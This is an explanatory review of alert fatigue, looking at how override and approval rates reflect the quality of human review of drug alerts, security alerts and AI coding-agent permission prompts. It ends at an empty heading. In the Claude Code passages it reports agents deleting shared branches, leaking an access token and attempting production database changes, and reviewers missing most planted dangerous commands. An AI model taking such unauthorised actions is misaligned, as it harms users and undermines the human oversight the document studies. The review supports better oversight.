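# Alert fatigue and override rates as evidence on rubber-stamp human approval

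## What override and approval rates can and cannot show

Alert fatigue is a fall in people's responsiveness to warnings, which researchers usually attribute to too many warnings or too many useless ones. It matters wherever an organisation relies on a person to stop something that a computer has flagged or proposed, such as a risky prescription, a suspicious login, a software change or a command that an AI system is about to run. Logs from these settings tend to show that the person let the action go ahead nearly every time. Such figures sometimes reflect rubber-stamping, meaning approval without the scrutiny that could have led to a refusal, but they don't prove it, as critics claim, because people doing the job well would often produce much the same figures. Much of the research on the subject is an attempt to tell the two apart.

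### A prescription and a command

A doctor in a primary care practice prescribes tamsulosin, a prostate drug, to a man whose medication list already includes sildenafil (Viagra). Together the two can cause a sharp drop in blood pressure, so a window opens over the order with an alert, a warning that appears when a rule or detector flags an item. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes how these alerts worked in 36 practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. If an interaction was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, the doctor picked a reason from a short list, such as "Will monitor as recommended", and the prescription went through. The override rate is the share of alerts that people dismiss in this way.

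Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, an Anthropic AI system that writes code and runs commands on the user's machine, to get an unfamiliar project running. In manual mode, this coding agent pauses before a command, displays `python3 setup.py`, and waits for a yes or a no. The pause is an approval gate, a step at which work cannot proceed until a person says yes, and the approval rate is the share of requests there that get a yes. The command looks routine, but as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, a yes authorises whatever code the script contains, and the prompt displays none of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists past incidents in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token, and attempted changes to a live production database. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check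 the default on most of its plans, but users can still choose to approve each action themselves.

A doctor who overrides a drug alert goes against a computer's advice, and a developer who approves an agent's command goes along with a computer's proposal, but both can carry on working after a click or two. Heeding the alert or rejecting the command takes more work, because the doctor then has to find another drug and the developer has to work out what is wrong with the command and what the agent should do instead.

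Organisations require human approval largely so that someone is accountable for the outcome and can stop the process. The European Union's AI Act, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises it, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and to intervene in them or stop them. Whether the person catches errors is a separate question, on which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found mixed research results, even though requiring human oversight is popular with legislators.

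### Why a high rate proves little

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that separate problem cases from ordinary ones. The same framing applies to any reviewer. Each item is either good or bad, and the reviewer either passes or stops it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer passes it | Reviewer stops it |
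|---|---|---|
| Item is bad | Miss | Catch |
| Item is good | Correct pass | False refusal |

The base rate is the share of bad items among all items before any checking. The catch rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer stops. An approval rate counts both misses and correct passes as a share of all requests, so it combines the reviewer's worst outcome with the most ordinary one. An override rate does the same for alerts, but a detector has already sorted those items, so the share of bad ones among them depends on how good the detector is as well as on the base rate.

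Suppose that 10,000 requests reach an approval gate, that 1% of them are bad, and that the reviewer never refuses a good one.

| Reviewer | Bad requests stopped | Bad requests passed | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches a seventh | 14 | 86 | 99.86% |
| Never looks | 0 | 100 | 100% |

If 1% of cases should be rejected, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of cases and one who approves everything without checking would approve 100%. This gap equals the base rate, so it would be smaller in many settings. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

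Refusals of harmless requests also make approval rates hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are bad. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random approves 97% and catches about three of the bad ones. A reviewer who catches all 100, and also rejects 200 harmless requests because they were not what was wanted, approves 97% too. A lower approval rate therefore does not show that a reviewer is careful either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the same 97% approval rate for permission prompts. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates, the reasons for rejection and the time that reviewers spend, but warns that frequent correction is not necessarily good oversight.

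Override rates also depend on how studies count alerts and overrides. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, found 1,449 alerts about contraindicated drug pairs in a year's log at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. Merging same-day repeats for the same doctor, patient and drugs left 531, and merging repeats across the year left 170. A doctor may cancel an order when the alert appears and enter the identical order again later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts this as an override if it happens within 48 hours, but a study that looked only at the first click would not.

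The rate alone is damning in one situation, when an operator never overrules a machine with a measured error rate above zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that such an operator is not reviewing, which seems right over a long enough run. If 1% of items are bad, a batch of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes roughly 300 items to bring that chance down to 5%.

### Sensible acceptance or reflex

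The remaining cases have two competing explanations. Nearly all the items may be harmless, and the reviewer, knowing this, reasonably passes them after a brief look. Or the reviewer may have stopped evaluating the items and now approves them by reflex.

Medical studies show that going ahead despite an alert can be sensible. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers accepted 11.8% of alerts about very severe interactions, while pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One frequent alert warned about two blood thinners whenever both prescriptions fell within a 14-day window, even if the patient never took them together. At Hokkaido, doctors could not dismiss the alert on the spot. They had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily, yet they went ahead with 111 of the 170 orders. A review of the patients'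 records found no incident from those combinations. Careless clicking seems an unlikely explanation for these overrides, although nearly all the doctors gave their reason as "others", which Nasuhara and colleagues thought might be a sign of negligence. In a review of nursing work, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) warn against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, since an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision.

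Approving drafts without reading them can even be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks drafts. Let *q* be the chance that a draft is defective, *κ* the average minutes needed to find a defect if there is one, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes lost later if it gets through. At first, checking finds defects at a rate of *q*/*κ* per minute, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes, so checking saves time overall only if *q* is above *κ*/(*c* − *R*). With Lijo's illustrative values of 5 minutes for *κ*, 10 for *R* and 600 for *c*, the threshold is about 0.85%, and below it the best policy is to pass everything unread.

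When *q* is above the threshold, the model's best checking time is *κ* times the natural logarithm of the ratio of *q* to the threshold. For the 1% base rate in the example above, that is about 50 seconds per item, and the reviewer would catch around 15% of the bad items, close to the "seventh" in the middle row of the table. If a miss did ten times as much harm, the same formula would give 12 minutes and a catch rate of 92%. So the middle reviewer might be negligent or might be using time wisely, depending on how much harm a miss does and whether the reviewer has judged the error rate correctly. The model also assumes that the reviewer weighs the later harm in full, but, as Lijo notes, that harm often falls on someone else.

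The evidence that people approve prompts by reflex comes partly from their own accounts. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. On this account, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined reports from users, some of whom had turned prompts off altogether to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

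Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. It suspects that users approve the requests out of habit, while conceding that most of the commands are probably safe. The rejected plans show that these users are willing to say no. However, users have more room to disagree with a plan, on taste or approach, than with a command to list some files, so either habit or the safety of the commands could explain the gap.

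### Evidence that can separate them

Four kinds of evidence show more than override or approval rates alone: expert re-review of past decisions, time spent on each item, how responses change as exposure grows, and tests with planted errors.

In expert re-review, specialists go back over old decisions and judge whether each was right. Overrides they judge right are called appropriate. Slight and colleagues took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and had a panel of physicians and pharmacists screen the 496 cases for dangerous combinations. The panel judged 68.2% of them appropriate. A pharmacist then checked the patients' records to see whether the prescribers had done what they said they would. (A physician independently read 80 of the records and agreed closely with the pharmacist, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement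 and 0 is chance.) Prescribers had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the monitoring took place in 43, so a reason picked from a menu is evidently weak evidence of intention.

Re-review cannot show how much attention a doctor gave a decision. If two-thirds of alerts should be overridden, a doctor who overrides every alert without reading it will be rated appropriate two-thirds of the time. Reviewers can address this by re-examining accepted alerts too, as *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* did, and checking whether doctors accept good alerts more often than bad ones. Re-review also needs good records. The emergency department log used in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* did not include doctors' reasons or outcomes, so there was no way to judge whether an override was right.

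Time per item is much easier to collect, because software can log it automatically. It is most useful for showing a lack of scrutiny, since nobody reads a long script in one second. A long time is much weaker evidence that scrutiny took place, because the clock also runs while the reviewer answers an email, and a short time may just mean that an expert recognised a harmless command. Even a real change in timing can be misread. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a rare letter T among Ls. When the researchers added trials with known targets and feedback, people took longer before declaring that there was no target (2.99 seconds against 2.76), which looks like a more thorough search. But in a later experiment with eye tracking, the added trials drew people's gaze towards target-like shapes without changing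 how many items they inspected.

Studies of exposure test whether a person's response weakens as alerts accumulate. If the alerts stay the same, a decline suggests habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly, whatever its content. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) took this approach with 66,049 alerts and 1,152 physicians, estimating the association between the strength of a physician's habit and dismissal. But alerts seldom stay the same. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) followed six new reminders month by month, and only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a fall. The fall was probably because patients had by then been vaccinated elsewhere.

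Learning is another confound, since someone who has seen 200 false warnings from the same rule has good reason to stop reading them. Ancker and colleagues also had no expert judgement of which overrides were appropriate, so they could not conclude that fewer overrides would mean fewer inappropriate ones. People can also move their scrutiny elsewhere. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often.

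A planted-error test measures the catch rate directly by inserting a known bad item among ordinary ones and recording whether the reviewer stops it. The most established version is threat image projection at airports, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. At many airports, screeners who fall below a set minimum must retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. That figure probably overstates how well they detect real threats, because screeners can learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small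 purse.

Planting targets also changes the performance it is meant to measure. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the added targets made people better at finding real ones, but mostly when those resembled the planted ones. The improvement is useful, but it complicates measurement, because a regularly tested workforce will look more alert than an untested one, and its score will be a poor guide to how well it catches dangers unlike those in the test.

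Artificial settings may bias the result the other way. In Anthropic's test, 1,053 paid testers caught about a seventh of planted dangerous commands. They worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no projects of their own to protect. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, so the direction of the error is uncertain. A low catch rate also does not show whether reviewers failed to look at the commands or looked and failed to understand them. Even an attentive reviewer can miss the danger when a prompt shows a command without its effects, and fewer prompts would not help that reviewer much.

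## How often doctors override drug alerts, and how often they are right

To judge whether doctors were right to override drug alerts, researchers have mainly had experts re-review the cases. The share of overrides judged right ranges from none to all. Part of that range comes from real differences between alerts, and a good deal of it comes from the rules the experts used.

### How an alert reaches the doctor

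When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks the new drug against each drug on the patient's medication list, using a table of known interactions. At the Harvard-affiliated practices that Slight and colleagues studied, the table held about 5,000 rules taken from commercial databases and reviewed by a committee. If an interaction was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop the interacting drug before going on. The doctor could override alerts about interactions one level less severe, and alerts about milder ones appeared without interrupting.

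A lookup like this uses little information about the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that nearly a third of the "very severe" alerts at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium concerned two drugs that both lengthen the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle. A long QT interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. Doctors overrode 83.6% of these alerts, often because the patient's QT interval was normal or because they were already monitoring it, and the software took neither into account. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* reports that most alerts from another hospital system were correct in content but many were irrelevant to the patient.

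Sometimes a doctor has to override an alert to follow its advice. If the alert recommends a blood test or a lower dose rather than a different drug, the doctor overrides it, prescribes the drug, and then orders the test. The log entry is the same if the doctor forgets the test.

### From 0% to 95% appropriate

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) combined 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4%, for alerts about drugs and kidney function, to 100%, for allergy alerts for outpatients with a recorded history of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

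For drug interactions alone, the review's abstract gives a range of 0% to 95% for the share of overrides that were appropriate, although the highest figure in its own results table is 84%. The 0% is based on 15 overrides from *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), which covered five months in the intensive-care units of one American hospital. The study included only overrides for which the doctor had picked the reason "Inaccurate warning", which made up 1% of all overrides there. The study's reviewers, a pharmacist and a research assistant, counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm, so hardly any override of a genuine interaction could count as appropriate.

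The share of overrides judged appropriate depends heavily on which alerts are counted. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined more than 16,000 interaction alerts in a newly installed commercial system. Doctors overrode nearly 96% of them, and reviewers judged 45.4% of those overrides appropriate. Among the high-priority alerts, doctors overrode 87%, and reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. A hospital that shows its doctors only high-priority alerts could therefore score very badly on appropriateness even if its doctors are no more careless than those elsewhere.

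Two studies with overlapping teams are the clearest sign that the share of overrides judged appropriate depends largely on method. Slight and colleagues studied 24,849 outpatient alerts from 2009 to 2011, of which doctors overrode 60.2%, and their panel judged 68.2% of the overrides it checked appropriate. Poly and colleagues list another outpatient study from the same years, with the same 60.2% override rate for interaction alerts, in which reviewers judged 12% of overrides appropriate. The two studies probably drew on much the same alerts, so the difference must come mostly from which overrides the researchers sampled and how strictly they judged them.

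Slight and colleagues sampled only the 62 heaviest overriders, so their figure is a poor guide to the average doctor. It may be too high or too low, because some of the 62 may have been careless and others may have had patients for whom the alerts didn't matter. The panel also judged overrides largely by drug pair. Its list of inappropriate combinations included tamsulosin with sildenafil, the pair in the prostate patient example. A doctor could therefore have been marked wrong for overriding the alert for a man who had taken both safely for years.

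Still, the result favours sensible acceptance over reflex. The heaviest overriders were right about two-thirds of the time, even though the system's managers had already removed many of the useless alerts. The result doesn't show that each of them overrode alerts sensibly, since 37 of the 62 had wrongly overridden at least three of the eight alerts sampled from their records.

### Judging a decision from the chart

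Most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed used a similar procedure. A group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their own clinical experience. Reviewers then checked the doctor's stated reason against the patient's chart and judged the override appropriate if the reason met the criteria. Reviewers agreed closely, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. The two reviewers behind the 0% figure agreed 94% of the time. High agreement means that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be too strict or too lenient.

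Hindsight is harder to deal with, because the chart that contains the doctor's reasons usually also contains what happened next. Reviewers may be more likely to approve an override if they can see that the patient was fine, and if they can see a serious bleed, they may condemn a decision that looked reasonable when the doctor made it. They also have more time than the doctor had, and they know that the alert is worth thinking about. Writing the criteria in advance reduces the effect of hindsight but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide whether each patient meets them.

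Doctors may have good reasons for an override that they don't record. In the sample that Slight and colleagues reviewed, doctors chose "Other" as their reason 98 times and typed an explanation only 18 times. The researchers searched the charts for the 80 unexplained cases and found a possible reason in 70, usually that the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. But the doctor may never have thought of the reason a reviewer finds years later.

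Other doctors gave a reason that the chart did not support. Of the 78 who chose "Patient has already tolerated combination", 15 had patients who had not been on the newer drug long enough to show tolerance. Slight and colleagues suspected that some prescribers had picked any reason that would let the order through. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many reasons described the alert as inaccurate, and that some left the matter to another party, even though other users often cannot see the reasons. A reviewer who accepts such a reason without checking it will credit the doctor with a safeguard that may not exist.

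### Do doctors treat dangerous alerts differently?

Comparing how often doctors override different kinds of alert is a way to test whether they do it by reflex, without anyone having to judge whether each override was right. A doctor who clicks through every alert without reading it will dismiss serious and trivial ones at about the same rate, while one who weighs them will dismiss some kinds much more than others.

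*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) covers 233,537 alerts that 2,872 clinicians in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania received from the same prescribing system over nine months of 2006. About one prescription in 15 set off an alert. Clinicians accepted 23% of the allergy alerts and 9.2% of the interaction alerts. The severity label on an interaction alert made little difference, as clinicians accepted 10.4% of the high-severity alerts and 7.1% of the low-severity ones.

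That looks like reflex, but two other results don't. Acceptance of high-severity alerts ranged from 2.2% to 43.1% depending on the classes of drug involved. The odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were also 97% lower if the patient had previously received the drug. At those odds, a clinician who accepted 20% of alerts about new drugs would accept less than 1% of alerts about drugs the patient had already had. Clinicians were evidently distinguishing between alerts, and a patient's history is a sensible thing to consider. But renewing an old prescription is also very routine, so some of these overrides may still have been reflexive, and a patient may have taken a drug for years without the second drug that makes it dangerous. On balance, these results support the view that clinicians were sensible about which alerts they accepted, but nobody reviewed the charts to see how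 many of the overrides were right.

Among more recent studies, the one with the highest override rate also provides the best evidence that doctors override alerts by reflex. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) counted 101,492 allergy alerts during 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, about 11 for each patient who had any. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of these overrides are easy to defend. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. For 70% of the alerts, the patient had already been given the drug, usually after the allergy was recorded. The researchers suggest that the hospital could safely silence between 52% and 70% of the alerts on those grounds.

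However, the override rate hardly changed with the circumstances. It was 98.8% when the patient had no record of receiving the drug, 98.7% when the drug exactly matched the recorded allergy, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians told the researchers informally that they anticipate the false alerts and pick a meaningless override reason, such as the default option. Masud and colleagues therefore offer "automatism" as an alternative explanation for their results. The study did not review the overrides individually, so nearly all of them could conceivably have been right, but doctors who were weighing each alert would probably have heeded alerts about anaphylaxis more often than alerts about an itch.

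A much rarer alert warned about NSAIDs (a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen) in patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, it appeared 2,361 times between 2020 and 2024, and prescribers overrode it 37% of the time. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken an NSAID before and 4% for everyone else. The Birmingham data show no distinction this sharp. The two alerts differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference in override rates to how often they appeared, but doctors clearly can still read an alert and act on it.

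In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient (33%), and in 13% of cases they gave no reason. Alanazi and colleagues took the stated reasons as a sign that most doctors were ready to deal with the consequences, but they did not check whether the monitoring happened, so the overrides could reflect either sound judgment or rubber-stamping.

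A hospital's overall override rate can also hide large differences between types of alert. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. Pooling all three gives an override rate of about 67%.

### Injuries after overrides in intensive care

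If reviewers judge overrides accurately, patients should come to more harm after the ones they call inappropriate. Five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five found more after the inappropriate ones. The most detailed followed intensive-care patients from July 2016 to April 2017. Doctors in that study overrode 88.5% of alerts, but the rate varied widely by type of alert. The last two columns of the table give adverse drug events, meaning injuries that a drug definitely or possibly caused, per 100 overrides.

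| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Events after inappropriate overrides | Events after appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Risk to older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 30.8 | 0 |

The same doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about risks to older patients, so they were not overriding by reflex. The kidney alerts were mostly unhelpful, and reviewers agreed with the doctors in seven cases out of eight. Few of the overrides for older patients were appropriate, but doctors had followed nearly all of those alerts, so the low appropriateness rate covers only a small number of mistakes. An appropriateness rate therefore needs to be read alongside the override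 rate. Dose alerts had the worst result in the table, because doctors overrode almost all of them and reviewers thought more than half of those overrides were wrong.

Across all types, there were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of an event were about six times higher after an inappropriate override, and those patients stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer.

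The sixfold figure calls for caution because 52 of the 56 events the study's reviewers found were only possibly due to the drug. Many were long QT intervals, not injuries a patient would have noticed. The criteria for an appropriate override also took account of the patient's earlier QT interval. A patient whose interval was already long was more likely both to have an override rated inappropriate and to cross the threshold for an event, so some of the association is probably built into the definitions. However, the people who judged whether an event had occurred did not know how the override had been rated, so the rating could not have biased their judgment.

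Smaller studies in intensive care found less harm. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) identified seven adverse drug events after more than 47,000 overridden alerts, and these were more likely when the doctor had been wrong to override. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found none after 43 overrides of alerts about contraindicated drug pairs. Edrees and colleagues counted 5.1 events per 100 overrides. Rates this far apart suggest that researchers were counting different things, but every study that compared appropriate and mistaken overrides found harm more likely after the mistaken ones. Most overrides in intensive care appear to be sound decisions, but some of the others harm patients.

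### How alerts can help when doctors dismiss most of them

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. This suggests that alerts can be useful even if doctors ignore nine in ten.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of those studies is poor. Only 13 were randomised trials, and eight of those found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 studies that looked at prescribing before and after a change or tracked it over time. Only two of the trials properly concealed which group the next participant would join, and just 12 of the other 56 studies allowed for seasonal changes in prescribing. Studies that find a benefit are also more likely to be published, and counting them gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. Of the ten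 studies where the effect of interaction alerts could be isolated, five found a benefit.

There is even less evidence on how alerts affect patients. Eleven studies reported on outcomes such as falls, kidney damage or length of stay, and seven found a benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of trials and cohort studies published up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction alerts on patients as unproven. It's reasonable to believe that alerts improve prescribing somewhat, but it's too early to say how much this protects patients.

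This is consistent with high override rates, because the comparison is with having no alerts at all. At Leuven, doctors accepted only a small share of alerts, but that still came to 4,521 over two years. After 453 of the overrides, a pharmacist raised the same problem and recommended a change, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. Some of the overrides were therefore mistakes by the doctors' own later judgement, but the doctors were willing to listen once someone had filtered out the warnings that didn't matter. In a survey at the hospital, 84 of 173 doctors said an alert had led them to change a prescription in the past three months, though only about one doctor in ten responded, and those who did may have been the most interested.

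Alerts can have a benefit on average even if doctors don't read them carefully. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts point to a real danger and doctors accept 100 alerts. If they choose at random, they will stop about ten dangerous prescriptions and needlessly abandon about 90 harmless ones. If they choose perfectly, they will stop all 100 dangerous ones. A large enough study would find an improvement in both cases, so the 58 favourable studies could reflect either sensible or reflexive acceptance. To distinguish the two, a study would need to report how many dangerous prescriptions still got through.

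Some of the benefit may also come from alerts that doctors overrode and then acted on, for example by ordering the recommended test. Slight and colleagues checked the charts for the 338 overrides that their panel judged appropriate, and found that the prescriber had done what the chosen reason implied in 214. Senior doctors followed through least often, with staff physicians doing so in 67 of 143 cases, compared with 49 of 59 for nurses and 33 of 34 for medical assistants. Those 214 overrides were 43% of all 496 in the sample, so fewer than half were both defensible when made and backed up by what the prescriber did afterwards. That share is too high for the overrides to have been pure reflex, but too low to show that the heaviest overriders were exercising careful judgement.

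## Rare problems and false alarms in security operations

Doctors override most drug alerts partly because few of the alerts matter for the patient. Security analysts, who watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, have the same problem on a much larger scale. Much of the problem arises because attacks are rare, and a detector looking for something rare will produce mostly false alerts even if it seldom makes a mistake. An analyst who knows this has good reason to expect the next alert to be false, and it is hard to say when that expectation becomes carelessness.

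### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The positive predictive value of a detector is the share of its alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on the base rate *p*, the detection rate *d* (the share of bad items that the detector flags) and the false-alarm rate *f* (the share of good items that it flags by mistake). A fraction *pd* of all items are bad and set off an alert, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* are good and set one off anyway, so:

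positive predictive value = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose software checks 10,000 events on a company's network and 10 of them are attacks. The software flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. That produces 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, is about 8%. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 92% of the time but would miss every attack the software found.

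Detecting more attacks hardly changes this. If the software flagged all 10 attacks, the positive predictive value would rise only to 9%. If it instead cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the value would rise to 47%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this arithmetic to software that detects break-ins. He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that generate a million log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day each leave traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 is bad. If the software flagged every bad record and raised one false alarm per 100,000 good records, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real, or 58% if it flagged only 70% of the bad records. At one false alarm per 1,000 good records, which Axelsson equated with about 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alerts would be real.

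People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such figures. This is the base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title. His example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

Axelsson also argued that a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alert if the positive predictive value was low, even if there were few enough alerts to investigate them all. The arithmetic can't establish this, because it is a claim about behaviour. He acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment in computer security, so he relied on research about operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded from it that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. If he was right, reducing the number of alerts won't restore attention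 unless a larger share of the remaining alerts are real. He also cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

### What an analyst does with an alert

A security operations centre is a team that monitors computers and networks for attacks, either for its own organisation or for paying clients. Central software collects logs and warnings from many tools and raises an alert when they match a rule. An analyst then finds out which machine is involved, what it is for, which programs were running and whether the activity is continuing. The analyst closes the alert if there is an innocent explanation, and otherwise escalates it to a senior colleague or the client. Most centres have a written "playbook" of steps for handling an alert.

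*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 people at seven security operations centres, five of them in Britain. Analysts said that the alert itself often doesn't contain the innocent explanation. One had learned to look up clients' working hours, since a client's network might go quiet on a Friday because nobody was at work. Another client sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alert because those words also appear in a common attack on databases.

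The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst, who told the researchers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This is an impression from a single centre, not a measurement. Survey respondents' figures varied widely. One said 1 in 100 of the alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

Alahmadi and colleagues also found that analysts used "false positive" for both false alarms, which have no security event behind them, and benign triggers, which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate cause. For example, a rule may report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java, which the company keeps because an old system needs it. The interviewees attributed most of their unwanted alerts to benign triggers. Both kinds of alert lower the positive predictive value, but a more accurate detector would remove only the false alarms. To stop the Java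 alert, the company has to upgrade the system or silence the rule, and silencing the rule leaves the weakness in place.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts collected over four years by the centre that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. The detector had therefore detected the activity it was designed to detect in about three-quarters of cases, but only 0.01% of alerts were connected with a successful attack.

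These figures don't mean that nine people read 100,000 alerts a day, since from 2020 the centre handled some of them automatically, for example by blocking the network addresses involved. Counting alerts also exaggerates the number of separate decisions. In November 2021 an attacker took over a server through a badly configured database and used it to probe other machines. That break-in accounted for about 1,100 alerts, nearly all from the server's activity after the takeover, and an analyst needed to take only one of them seriously. But the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in those years.

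In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees real alerts from their own centre and asked whether each pointed to a genuine security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their answers correctly. The score is hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of alerts. If five in six were false, someone who called all of them false would have done just as well. The weak justifications could mean that the employees were guessing, or that they recognised familiar patterns they couldn't put into words. Either possibility is a concern for an employer that relies on written reasons to check its analysts' work.

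Dismissing a real alert can do serious harm. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, newly installed software detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Whether the Minneapolis team was careless depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be false. A team that receives mostly false alerts will sometimes dismiss a real one even if it considers each alert sensibly.

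### When to stop an item, and when to look at all

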